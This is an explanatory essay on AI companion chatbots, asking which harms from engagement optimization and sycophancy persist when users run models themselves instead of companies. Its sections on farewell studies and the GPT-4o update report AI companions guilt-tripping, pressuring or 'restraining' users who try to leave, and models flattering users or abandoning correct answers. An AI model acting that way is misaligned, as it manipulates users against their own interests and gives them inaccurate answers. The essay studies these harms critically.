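# Which risks of AI chatbots remain when the user, and not a company, is in control

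## What does it mean for a risk to persist under user control?

An AI companion is an AI system with which a person has a bond like that with a friend, relative or romantic partner, whether or not its maker intended this. Most are chatbots, programs that answer in ordinary language, and a company usually runs them. Critics attribute many of the harms of chatbots to this arrangement, because a company that earns money while people keep talking has reason to flatter them, encourage their attachment and make leaving hard. But some people run chatbots on their own machines, where nobody profits from keeping them talking, so any harm they still suffer needs another explanation.

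Suppose a user tells her AI companion that she is grateful for it and that it feels like the only one who truly understands her. On a company's app, the message goes to the company's servers. The company chose the model, wrote instructions that she never sees, and can test on thousands of people which style of reply brings them back. She could instead use SillyTavern, a free chat program, with a model running on her own PC, as its guide *Self-hosted AI models* explains. Then the message stays on her machine. She picked the model and wrote the character herself, and nobody gains if she chats for longer.

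A chatbot that a person runs at home and one that a company runs may give similar replies. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) reports how several models answered almost exactly this message. The warmest reply came from Gemma-3, a Google model that anyone can download and run at home. It said that the words meant "so much", that they brightened its day, and that it was there if the user wanted to talk. OpenAI's o3-mini, which runs only on company servers, took a similar tone but added that the user deserved support from the people around her. Phi-4, a downloadable model from Microsoft, mentioned professional counselors.

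### Who trains, who runs, who decides

In complaints about chatbots, "the company" can mean the developer, which trains the model, or the deployer, which offers it to users as a service. Meta is both when it uses its own models to run the characters on Instagram, while a start-up that rents a model from OpenAI for its companion app is only a deployer. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, anyone can download and run on their own hardware. A user can run such a model without a deployer, but still depends on the developer that trained it.

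User control means that the user decides which model runs, what instructions it gets, and when it changes or stops, regardless of who trained it. A harm is persistent if it leaves people worse off than they would be without the AI, even when the deployer has no commercial motive.

Few companion users have this kind of control. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) reanalyzes a survey of 467 adults in the United States and Britain who talk with AI for social purposes. Of these, 74.9% named a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT as their companion, and 19.7% named a dedicated companion app. In the Reddit community that *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) examines, ChatGPT accounted for 36.7% of companions and local or open-source models for 1.3%. Evidence about user control therefore comes from a small and probably unusual group of companion users.

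### How a company trains for engagement

Developers build a chatbot in three main stages. In pre-training, they train a model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. In instruction tuning, they train it to imitate example answers so that it responds to requests. In preference training, people or other models judge which of two answers is better, and further training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the preferred ones.

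Engagement optimization is training or designing a system to increase how long or how often people use it. It can happen in these same stages. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is an insider account of how Meta did it. The team started from Llama 3.1, one of Meta's open-weight models, and refined it over 15 versions for the characters that users talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators ranked pairs of replies by how engaging they were. The team trained a scoring model on those rankings, then used it to train the chat model toward higher-scoring replies. Other models predicted from real traffic whether a user would give a thumbs up or continue talking within ten minutes, and the team used those predictions to help select training examples.

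Meta then tested each new version against the one already in service for seven days on a random group of users. Seven of the eight versions launched to the public raised engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth, which reflects how regularly users engaged during the week, and 19.4% in depth, the average amount of engagement among those who engaged at all.

So engagement optimization has a measurable effect, but Nie and colleagues did not measure whether the extra conversation hurt anyone. They also report that the characters became better at doing what users asked, with instruction following rising from 59.2% to 84.8%. The same process improved the model's ability to hold attention and to obey its users, which makes it harder to attribute a given behavior to the company's interest rather than the user's wishes.

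### Four places a harm can come from

A chatbot's reply depends on its parameters and the text it receives. In Meta's system, that text consists of a system prompt (standing instructions for the model), a description of the character, and the conversation so far. The parameters and these three kinds of text correspond roughly to four possible sources of harm.

The deployer's motives shape a chatbot through the system prompt, any extra training like Meta's, and the features around the chat, such as notifications and paid tiers. When the chatbot runs on a home computer, these influences are either absent or under the user's control.

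A model's parameters store what it learned in training, so anyone who downloads the model gets that too. Kaffee and colleagues sent four models 368 prompts covering 31 behaviors common among people who seek companionship, such as naming the AI or confiding loneliness. Another model graded each reply for traits that encourage a bond (flattery, human-like claims, attempts to prolong the chat) and for traits that set boundaries. All four models, none of which was a dedicated companion product, tended to encourage a bond more than set boundaries.

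The user's own choices include which model and character to use, how many hours to spend, and what to confide. People make such choices on company platforms too. *A large-scale analysis of public-facing, community-built chatbots on Character.AI* (2025) examines 2.1 million characters written by users of that commercial service and finds toxic relationships among the themes. Other people choose very little. According to *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 74.8% of regular chatbot users do not usually change the default tone.

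Finally, the conversation itself can create risk, because every exchange becomes part of the input for the next reply. If a user voices a suspicion and the model responds with sympathy, both messages feed into its next answer. Over time, this can build a pattern that neither the user nor a developer designed or would have chosen at the outset.

Companion users seem to sense this mixture. Respondents surveyed in *Large Language Lovers* (2026) ranked themselves as the strongest influence on the relationship, followed by the AI and then the company behind it, although the difference between the AI and the company was not statistically significant. These rankings are impressions, and a user cannot see from inside a chat which part of a reply came from a hidden instruction and which from training.

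### A map of causes, and a definition of harm

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) tries to identify the causes systematically. It starts with a trait, such as the lack of a natural end to a relationship with an AI, and traces it back to possible causes and forward to basic harms, such as reduced autonomy or poorer relationships with other people. The same eight causes recur throughout.

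Three of the eight causes belong mainly to business: commercial incentives, short product-design cycles, and misaligned objectives such as training for engagement. The other five could operate just as well on a hobbyist's computer. Companions are digital, so they never age and can answer at any hour. Their training data contains examples of the bad behavior. Society has no settled norms for relationships with AI. Designers try to make companions believable, so that users suspend disbelief about the companions' feelings and desires. Designers also put what a person wants now, which Knox and colleagues call first-order agency, ahead of what the person wants on reflection, which they call second-order agency. Their example is handing a cigarette to someone who craves one but also wants to quit.

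User control may strengthen this last cause. The company behind a commercial app could refuse a user's harmful request, whether or not it does, while someone who writes the character's instructions at home gets what he asks for.

Knox and colleagues use the term high attachment anxiety for an AI companion that acts needy or jealous. One explanation is commercial, and they cite an analysis in which popular companion apps commonly responded to a user's goodbye with guilt appeals and similar tactics. But models also train on novels and web forums where jealous lovers are common, and some users want a jealous companion. Character.AI, for example, hosts a character named "possessive boyfriend". Both of these causes can exist without a company that profits from the jealousy.

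Other traits depend far more on the company. A company can discontinue a companion that people love, but a user who has the files on their own disk can keep using it. Some traits get worse under user control. Knox and colleagues worry about companions whose state users can edit, since someone might reset the companion to an earlier point after every quarrel and never practice making up. The person who holds the files has the most freedom to do this.

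All of these causal links are hypotheses. Knox and colleagues collected traits from real incidents, expert discussion and science fiction, kept those they thought were plausibly harmful, and call their map speculative. They leave the testing to later work, including randomized trials. They also give little attention in their diagram to links among the causes themselves, although they mention that commercial incentives could lead to short design cycles. This gap matters for what persists under user control, because removing the commercial incentive may also weaken several other causes on the list.

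Their definition of harm compares a world with the companion to two alternatives, one without it and one with a more responsibly designed companion. A companion harms people if it leaves them worse off overall than they would have been in at least one of these alternatives. A companion that eases a man's loneliness could therefore still harm him, if a better design would have eased it without drawing him away from his friends. The test for persistent harm is narrower because it uses only the comparison with no AI. A self-hosted companion can therefore leave its user no worse off than having no AI and still be worse than it needed to be.

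### The arithmetic of attribution

The share of harm that depends on a commercial deployer can be written as a sum:

**Total harm = (harm under a commercial deployer − harm under user control) + (harm under user control − harm with no AI)**

The first bracket is the harm that goes away when the user takes over. The second is the harm that persists.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 12 of 100 people who use a company's companion app seriously withdraw from their friends. If the same 100 people ran the companion themselves, 9 would withdraw, and if they used no AI at all, 5 would. The AI then accounts for 12 − 5 = 7 cases. Of those, 12 − 9 = 3 go away under user control and 9 − 5 = 4 persist.

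The 3 is a net figure, because a company that hosts a model can also protect people. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the ways: the company can monitor use, investigate abuse, update safeguards, revoke access or withdraw the model. It can do none of these with a copy that someone has downloaded. Moving the model to a home computer might therefore prevent 5 cases that the company's motives would have caused and add 2 that its safeguards would have caught. If the safeguards prevent more harm than the motives cause, the first bracket is negative and user control makes matters worse.

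The equation holds for any three numbers, because harm under user control is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out. The middle number, the 9, is hard to determine. It has to describe how the app's users would fare if they ran the same companion themselves, but researchers can usually observe only a different group of people using a different model.

First, the people in the two groups may differ. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people who run their own models tend to have more friends to begin with, so only 2 in 100 of them would withdraw without any AI, compared with 5 in 100 app users. If AI adds 7 cases per 100 in both groups, a researcher finds 12 cases among the app users and 9 among the self-hosters, exactly as before, and concludes that user control prevents 3. It actually prevents none, because 12 in 100 app users would still withdraw if they ran the models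 on their own computers.

There is good reason to expect such differences. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 134 posts and 2,270 comments from r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit community for people who run models themselves. Members wanted privacy, control, cheap experimentation and freedom from content filters, and they complained of a steep learning curve and painful installation. People who persist despite these difficulties are unlikely to resemble the British majority who leave the tone setting alone. It is harder to say which way the difference would skew a comparison. Technically confident users might view the model with more detachment, while users seeking uncensored erotic role-play, one of the uses that members defended, might view it with less.

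Even two company services attract different users. *Digital Companionship* (2025) recruited a sample in which ChatGPT users averaged about 32 years old and Replika users about 39.

A difference between models can also be mistaken for an effect of user control. Suppose the app runs a warm, clinging model and the self-hosters happen to favor a cooler one. The self-hosters do better, with 9 cases against 12, but the company could have had the same improvement by switching models. The results of Kaffee and colleagues show how badly this can mislead. Of the four models they tested, Gemma-3 encouraged companionship the most and Phi-4 the least, and both are open-weight. The company-hosted o3-mini and Claude-4 fell in between. A researcher who used Gemma-3 to represent user control would conclude that control makes companions more clinging, and one who used Phi-4 would conclude the opposite.

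Capability differs as well. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, and in 2026 the US standards agency NIST placed DeepSeek V4, a Chinese open-weight model, about 8 months behind the American leaders. Home users also often run compressed versions, which Lee and colleagues found often circulate without any standard quality check. A less capable model might be less persuasive or lose track of a distressed user's story. Either would change the outcome for reasons unrelated to the deployer's motives.

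A trial could deal with both problems by randomly assigning people to a company's app or to a home installation of the same model. It would have to recruit people willing to use either, and few committed users of one may be willing to use the other.

### Three imperfect test cases

Without such a trial, the evidence comes from three kinds of chatbot that lack the usual commercial deployer: community-hosted companions, nonprofit or public chatbots, and models that people run locally. Each also differs from commercial chatbots in several other ways.

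**Community-hosted companions** are companions that users write, share and run themselves, usually on an open-weight model. The label can also cover companions that users only partly control. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) reports interviews with ten women who had built or modified their own companions. Six had no programming experience beforehand, so building a companion is not limited to engineers. Their companions ran on general-purpose models, in some cases through a company's official app with added memory files, and a company could still change the underlying model. Nine of the ten described at least one AI as a romantic partner, but the study recruited people who already had a sustained relationship with their companion, so it cannot show how often building one leads to attachment.

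Other people's decisions also affect these users through the software they install. Feng and colleagues read the code of twelve open-source projects, without running it. One of them, dylan-heartbeat, prompts the model after a period of silence and sends the user whatever it writes, unless the model produces a specific marker for staying quiet. Critics would probably call this engagement optimization in a commercial app. In this freely published add-on it is the default, and a user who installs the add-on without reading the code has made no decision about it.

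Small sites can also be commercial. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes fringe companion sites that took in users banned from the big platforms. These sites can make money from that traffic, and some court young users with characters built around incest, coercion and self-harm. Harm on such sites is therefore not evidence of what happens without a profit motive.

**Nonprofit and public chatbots** have a deployer but no owners who profit. Users have no more control than on a commercial service, so comparing the two can separate the effect of the profit motive from the effect of user control. But the comparison doesn't hold purpose constant. A public body may offer a chatbot for health questions or schoolwork, and people who come for that differ from people looking for a friend. The model may also still come from a commercial developer. And a nonprofit can try to increase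 usage too. Knox and colleagues count an organization's performance indicators, along with its corporate form, among the decisions that shape a companion. A charity that reports active users to its funders has a reason to want more of them.

Locally run models remove the deployer most completely, along with its supervision. Their users are more likely to be the unusual ones described above, and the models still reflect the developer's work.

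That last point limits what we can learn about profit from such models. As members of r/LocalLLaMA observed, training a strong model costs so much that only a few large companies now do it. Someone who downloads Llama 3.1 avoids the 15 rounds of refinement that Meta put its Instagram characters through, but still gets the preference training Meta gave the base model, along with whatever commercial judgment went into it. Downloading the model prevents Meta from acting on its motives from then on, but doesn't undo what Meta has already done.

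Political censorship is an unusually clear example of a developer's influence persisting after a user downloads a model. In September 2025 NIST reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that one DeepSeek model did so in 5% of its answers in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models. The testers ran the downloaded weights themselves, so the answers did not pass through a company's filter. NIST later found heavy censorship in the Chinese answers of another open-weight model, Kimi K2 Thinking, and relatively little in its English ones. Propaganda is different from a companion chatbot's clinginess, but if training can fix a political line in a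 model's parameters, it can also fix a habit of flattery there, and studies of preference training suggest that it does.

Users can alter the models they download. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) counts thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards, and notes that an open-weight model often passes through many parties before reaching the user. Its behavior may then reflect the original developer, a hobbyist who retrained it, someone else who compressed it, and the user's instructions, so a survey of the user's well-being cannot separate these influences.

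Fully open models give researchers a better chance of finding where in training a behavior first appears. Their developers publish as much as they can of the training data, the recipe and the intermediate versions, so researchers can put the same prompt to one model before and after each stage. Kaffee and colleagues conclude that companionship behavior emerges from instruction tuning, but they tested only finished models, so their data cannot separate the effect of instruction tuning from that of the preference training that usually follows it.

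## Which harms depend on who runs the service?

If chatbots are harmful because companies want to keep people talking, the harm should be easiest to see when a user tries to end a conversation, since until then the user and the company both want it to continue. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studies this moment, and its results are the strongest evidence for blaming the business model.

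Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, which all tend to bring in more when people stay longer or keep coming back. Many users say goodbye before they leave. De Freitas and colleagues found a farewell in 23.2% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in 11.5% of those with Flourish, a wellness companion. The share could exceed half in very long conversations. The app can therefore detect when a user is about to leave. De Freitas argued in an interview for Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that an app with this incentive will act on it unless users notice.

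### Six ways to answer a goodbye

To see how apps respond to goodbyes, the team sent 200 to each of six popular companion apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion before the researchers sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." Two authors then judged whether each of the 1,200 replies was manipulative. The test included no real users, and each conversation lasted only minutes.

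PolyBuzz gave manipulative replies 59% of the time, Talkie 57%, Replika 31%, Character.ai 26.5% and Chai 13.5%. Flourish gave none. The other five together gave 374 manipulative replies in 1,000, or 37.4%, the figure in the October 2025 version of the paper.

De Freitas and colleagues gave 43% in an earlier version and do not explain the change. Including Flourish would not account for it, because its 200 harmless replies would lower the average to 31.2%. Leaving out Chai would account for it, since the other four apps average 43.4%. This is only an inference from the averages, and the team may instead have collected or coded some replies again. Either way, the headline figure depends heavily on which apps are included.

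The manipulative replies fell into six types. The table gives the share of each, with results from two later experiments.

| Tactic | What the reply does | Share of manipulative replies | Average messages sent after the goodbye | Intent to quit the app (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral reply, for comparison | Lets the user go | – | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| Premature exit | Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% | 0.98 | 47.9 |
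| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving hurts the AI | 21.1% | 0.93 | 70.0 |
| Emotional pressure to respond | Presses the user with questions | 19.8% | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| Fear of missing out | Dangles a reason to stay | 15.5% | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | Describes stopping the user from going | 13.4% | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if nothing had happened | 3.2% | not tested | not tested |

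Some replies used more than one tactic, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

### Do the tactics hold people?

De Freitas and colleagues then ran experiments with more than 3,300 US adults. In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion the researchers had built on GPT-4. Each person sent a farewell and got either a neutral reply or a reply using one of five tactics copied from the apps. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

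All five tactics made people stay longer and write more than the neutral reply did. The teaser, in which Jessie's reply hinted at "one more thing" before the user left, had the largest effect. People who got it sent 3.60 further messages on average, against 0.23 in the neutral group, and stayed in the chat for 98 seconds instead of 16. The increase is only about three messages, but it is more than 14 times the neutral group's average, (3.60 − 0.23) / 0.23 ≈ 14.7, which is the source of the widely quoted "up to 14 times".

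Curiosity explained why people stayed after the teaser, and anger explained some of the extra writing under every tactic. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply. The person repeated that they were leaving in 75.4% of them and answered the chatbot politely in 42.8%. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the teaser worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so it doesn't depend on an established bond.

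In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange and rated it. Needy or coercive replies made them much more inclined to quit the app, while the teaser had no detectable effect on this. A company that tracked its own data would therefore learn to favor the tactic that best keeps users and that they resent least. This is the strongest argument against the business model, because the company could manipulate people without knowing it.

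### Where do the tactics come from?

The same table contains evidence against that account. The two most common tactics in the apps, guilt about leaving early and displays of hurt, were the least effective at keeping people chatting. Displays of hurt also made readers much more likely to want to quit. Companies that had tuned their farewells for profit would presumably use more teasers.

The companies may never have tuned how their companions respond to goodbyes. The clinging may come from the models' training data or from the way individual characters were written. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, De Freitas and colleagues talked to randomly chosen popular characters, many of which users may have written. A line in which the companion grabs the user's arm reads more like role-play than a retention strategy. The researchers leave open whether the tactics come from optimizing the model,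 from developers' instructions or from side effects of fine-tuning.

The apps with ads weren't consistently more manipulative either. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried ads at the time, and among the apps that manipulated users at all, these three had the two highest rates and the lowest.

The experiments also show that the tactics can work without a company behind them. Jessie's lines came from researchers who had nothing to gain from a longer chat, and they still kept people talking. The same sentence from a model on a home computer would probably keep its user talking too. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt*, a 2026 summary of the research, adds that people who perceive manipulative intent respond less to the curiosity hook. Someone chatting with a model on their own machine has no company to suspect, so they may be less guarded against it.

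The deployer does control how often such a sentence appears and whether anyone can stop it. A home user who dislikes a clinging goodbye can rewrite the character's instructions or switch models, while a Replika user can mostly put up with it or leave.

### One well-behaved company

Flourish is a public benefit corporation, a company that may make a profit but is also legally committed to a public purpose. De Freitas and colleagues predicted before the test that it would not manipulate users when they said goodbye, and they found no cases in 200 tries. The true rate under those test conditions is therefore probably below 1.5%.

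We cannot tell from this result whether the company's legal form is the reason. Flourish was also built for mental wellness, offered one companion instead of a catalog of characters, and sold no premium add-ons when the researchers tested it. It may also have used a different model and different instructions. Collecting more replies would not help, because they would still all come from one company. Even if legal form had no effect and exactly one of the six apps was clean, the chance that it would be the benefit corporation was one in six.

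A better test would run the same model, with the same instructions, under several kinds of owner, or follow one company as it changes how it earns money. Neither test exists for farewells. However, some companies have published papers on how they train models on users' reactions, and these give a closer view of the business interest.

### How a user's reaction becomes a reward

Chai, one of the apps in the farewell study, described its method early. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, started from GPT-J, an open-weight model that they ran in a version fine-tuned on novels. They went through logs of past conversations and labeled each reply 1 if the user wrote back and 0 if the conversation ended there. A second, much smaller model learned to predict that label, which gave every possible reply a score:

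**Score of a reply = probability that the user continues, given the reply and the conversation so far**

For each user message, GPT-J wrote several candidate replies, usually four, and the app sent the one that the scorer rated highest. If pleading or flattery kept people writing, the scorer could learn to favor it without anyone at Chai deciding that it should. In live tests, the method lengthened conversations by up to 70%.

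A chatbot can retain more users without making conversations much longer. In a 30-day test, a scorer that predicted whether the user would write back made conversations 23.6% longer and raised retention, the share of users still active at the end, by 12.1%. A scorer that predicted whether the user would accept the reply rather than ask for another made conversations only 3.6% longer but raised retention by 24.7%. Combining the two raised retention by 30.3%.

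A company that relies on monthly subscriptions needs people to renew, and every extra message uses computing power, which complicates the charge that companies want people to talk as long as possible. Chai's better signal for retention was whether people rejected the replies they got. Because a company can use that signal both to serve users and to exploit them, it is hard to say where one ends and the other begins.

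In these tests, Irvine and colleagues used Chai's engagement scorer only to choose among GPT-J's replies, without changing the model's parameters. Someone who downloaded the chat model alone would not get the scorer. But Chai published its models and code, so a hobbyist could choose to add a similar one. And if a company used such scores to train the chat model itself, which Irvine and colleagues named as a next step, anyone who downloaded the trained model would also get the effects of that training.

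Two years later, Chai's app had the lowest rate of manipulative replies to users' goodbyes among the five apps that produced any. The app may have changed a lot in between, but a published history of rewarding engagement did not predict which app would manipulate users most.

Other companies reward approval because it predicts retention. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a system whose main reward is the predicted chance that a user will react to a reply with "Love", a signal that correlates with long-term use. Across ten past updates, the predicted and actual rates of Love reactions had a correlation of 0.95. The paper warns that using this reward alone would overweight a narrow quality, mainly positive tone, and recommends separate checks for helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

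Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot called Ash, used a simulation to test how much retention a company would gain by skipping those checks. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) replayed 1,500 openings of real conversations with a simulated user. At each turn, Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, generated four candidate replies, and a scorer picked one. Picking the reply most likely to make the user agree raised predicted retention by 1.47 percentage points. Picking replies using a balanced mix of 26 signals, which also rewarded insight and penalized complaints, raised it by 1.54 points.

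So a company that cares only about retention may get nearly all the retention it can by telling people what they will agree with. The simulated users also wrote shorter messages and expressed fewer insights. They showed fewer signs of distress, but Zhu and colleagues think this is because they disclosed less, not because they felt better. The team trusts the simulation to rank strategies but not to measure the size of their effects, so the small gap between 1.47 and 1.54 means little.

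Llama 3.3 already gave agreeable answers some of the time, and the scorer made them more frequent. A home user who runs the model without the scorer gets fewer agreeable answers, but still gets some.

In a three-week test with about 6,700 users in each group, Slingshot deployed a model trained on the balanced mix. The share of users who came back was 2.15 percentage points higher after one day and 2.60 points higher after seven. Expressions of insight and positive feeling also rose, as did agreement. Training partly for retention can therefore coincide with signs of benefit. However, the researchers work for the company, and they could not measure depression symptoms at that scale.

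### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and three days later began to withdraw the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

OpenAI first attributed GPT-4o's sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback, in a statement reproduced in a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). It later explained that it had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that the changes had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. The programmer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's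 early assessment that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news summary of the episode, reports that some testers inside OpenAI found the model slightly "off", but that users liked it in A/B tests, which compare two versions on live traffic. OpenAI followed the users' preference over the testers' concerns.

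The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings measured approval, not revenue, so a charity that trained on them could have made the same mistake. Commercial pressure could explain why OpenAI put the new version's popularity above its testers' doubts, but its account doesn't establish whether it did. The phrase about the main reward "holding sycophancy in check" also suggests that GPT-4o already tended to flatter users, and that training on the ratings weakened the check on this tendency.

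Plaintiffs have since raised the question of motive in court. In November 2025, seven lawsuits in California accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative, according to an Associated Press report summarized in the Japanese case list 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう. In October 2026, eight US states sued the company on the same day. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that many of the claims resemble those that Meta settled that August. Texas also sued, alleging among other things that ChatGPT is addictive to children (*Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*, Law360).

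These are allegations. Internal documents could show whether OpenAI knowingly accepted more flattery in return for more use, and lawsuits are one of the few ways to make such documents public. OpenAI's disclosures establish only that it used user approval in training and that the result was bad enough to withdraw.

### Losses that a deployer can impose

A deployer can also hurt people without trying to keep them talking. De Freitas and colleagues found in earlier research that users reported reactions resembling grief after Replika removed erotic role-play from its app in 2023. The harm came from the company's power to change a companion that users loved. The pursuit of engagement explains it poorly, because the company removed something that its most attached users valued.

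OpenAI used the same kind of power over GPT-4o. It removed the model from ChatGPT's menu when it launched GPT-5, then brought it back after some paying users said they needed more time and preferred its warmth. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave users 15 days' notice that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It explained that newer models now offered more warmth and more control over tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That share is 100,000 people for every 100 million users, and OpenAI acknowledged that the loss would frustrate some of them.

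Users of a nonprofit companion service would still risk losing their companion. The nonprofit could retire a model because its grant ran out, or remove erotic role-play because its board objected.

A local copy removes, or nearly removes, the risk that a company will alter the chatbot or switch it off, because the files are on the user's own disk. The user can keep the character description and saved conversations there too. The remaining risks are the user's own carelessness and the temptation to replace the model with a newer one.

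This protection covers only models that a developer has released for download. OpenAI never released GPT-4o this way, so anyone who builds a replacement at home has to start from another model. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from the app, it left the model available for the time being through its API, the paid connection that programmers use. Some people could therefore keep using GPT-4o in their own software, but it still ran on OpenAI's servers and under the company's terms.

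Permanence has a cost too: had people been able to download the April 2025 version of GPT-4o, OpenAI could not have recalled it.

### Advertising and intimate conversations

Advertising gives a deployer a more direct interest in long conversations than subscriptions do, because each extra minute is another chance to show an ad. It could also tempt a company to let advertisers influence what the companion recommends, although the farewell study did not test for this. A model running at home has no advertisers behind it and shows no ads unless the user installs them, so the harms from advertising disappear almost by definition. Any bias toward particular brands that the model learned in training would remain.

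Companies that show no ads also collect conversations. People tell companions about their sex lives, their marriages and their thoughts of suicide, and on a hosted service these conversations pass through someone else's computers. Chai trained its scorer on 50 million partial conversations and then published the data in anonymized form. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action in September 2026, alleging that outside contractors review millions of private conversations without users' consent.

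Companies have a profit motive to keep this material, since it can improve a product or help sell one. But a service with better intentions collects it too. De Freitas and colleagues counted farewells in 20,810 conversations from Flourish, the app that never manipulated its simulated users. Slingshot asks people to opt in before it uses their de-identified conversations for research, which is better practice than many users are probably used to, but it still stores the conversations on its systems.

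If the model runs on the user's home computer, contractors cannot read the chats and companies cannot train on them. If a companion has a homemade interface but calls a company's model over the internet, that company still receives every message.

### What Virginia's commission concluded

Lawmakers have had to act before these questions were settled. Sixteen US states passed chatbot laws in the first seven months of 2026. Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) reviewed the research for the state legislature, and its report, *AI Chatbots* (2026), found little evidence that particular design features cause emotional harm in the population at large. Many studies are small or short, and the products change while researchers study them. JCOTS nonetheless sees an emerging consensus among scholars that design for maximum engagement is a policy concern, and it recommends legislation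 without waiting for better evidence.

One comparison it cites suggests that the product matters. In a study of how chatbots handle adolescents' mental health emergencies, general-purpose chatbots responded appropriately more than 80% of the time and companion chatbots only 22.2%. Deployers' choices could explain this gap, but so could differences between the underlying models.

JCOTS also stresses that design features can do harm even when developers or deployers don't intend it. User control would remove only some of the risky features it lists. Login streaks, unlockable rewards and hard-to-find exit buttons are part of the app, so they disappear when the user stops using that app. Constant availability, confident errors and human-like talk of feelings come with the model or the medium, so they remain when the chatbot runs on a home computer. So does sycophancy, which JCOTS traces to the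 way developers train models on human feedback.

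## Do models flatter users because companies profit from it?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users even when this makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse. OpenAI's account of its GPT-4o update and Virginia's review both pointed to training on human feedback as a cause. If people rate agreeable answers higher, any developer that trains on those ratings could produce a sycophantic model, whether or not it profits from the flattery.

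### The usual explanation

Much of the evidence for this explanation goes back to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The team, mostly at Anthropic, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologized and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy could also fall when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, by as much as 27% for Llama 2, the only tested model that people could download.

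All five assistants had been trained with human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues studied which answers people preferred. They used 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful answer in each pair. GPT-4 compared the answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, and a regression estimated how much each feature affected the crowdworkers' choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer they chose. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%, and crowdworkers also favored truthful answers. When the team optimized answers against the model of human preferences used to train Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. The team concluded that human preferences were probably part of the cause, though later writers often repeat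 a stronger claim.

Newer data weaken it further. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, compared the answers people preferred with those they passed over in three datasets. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more validating in 35.5% of pairs and less validating in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where website visitors vote between two models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collects judgments from five countries. Ties in validation were the most common result in all three.

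Much of this preference was also reasonable, because people favored validation when the user was right. When the user made a mistaken moral claim, Chatbot Arena voters favored the more validating answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters favored the less validating one by 2.3 points. So people don't always reward flattery, and a developer's choice of raters and instructions affects how much of it ends up in the data.

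### From a rating to a habit

A slight preference can still have a large effect, depending on how hard the developer trains on it. In the classic form of preference training, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback or RLHF, the developer trains the chat model to earn high scores from a reward model, a scoring model like the one Meta built for its characters, without moving too far from its earlier behavior. In theory this problem has an exact solution, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses as its starting point and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) states in this form:

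**New probability of an answer = old probability × exp(reward / β) / Z**

Z only rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. β sets how strongly training holds the model to its old behavior, and a smaller β lets the model move further from it.

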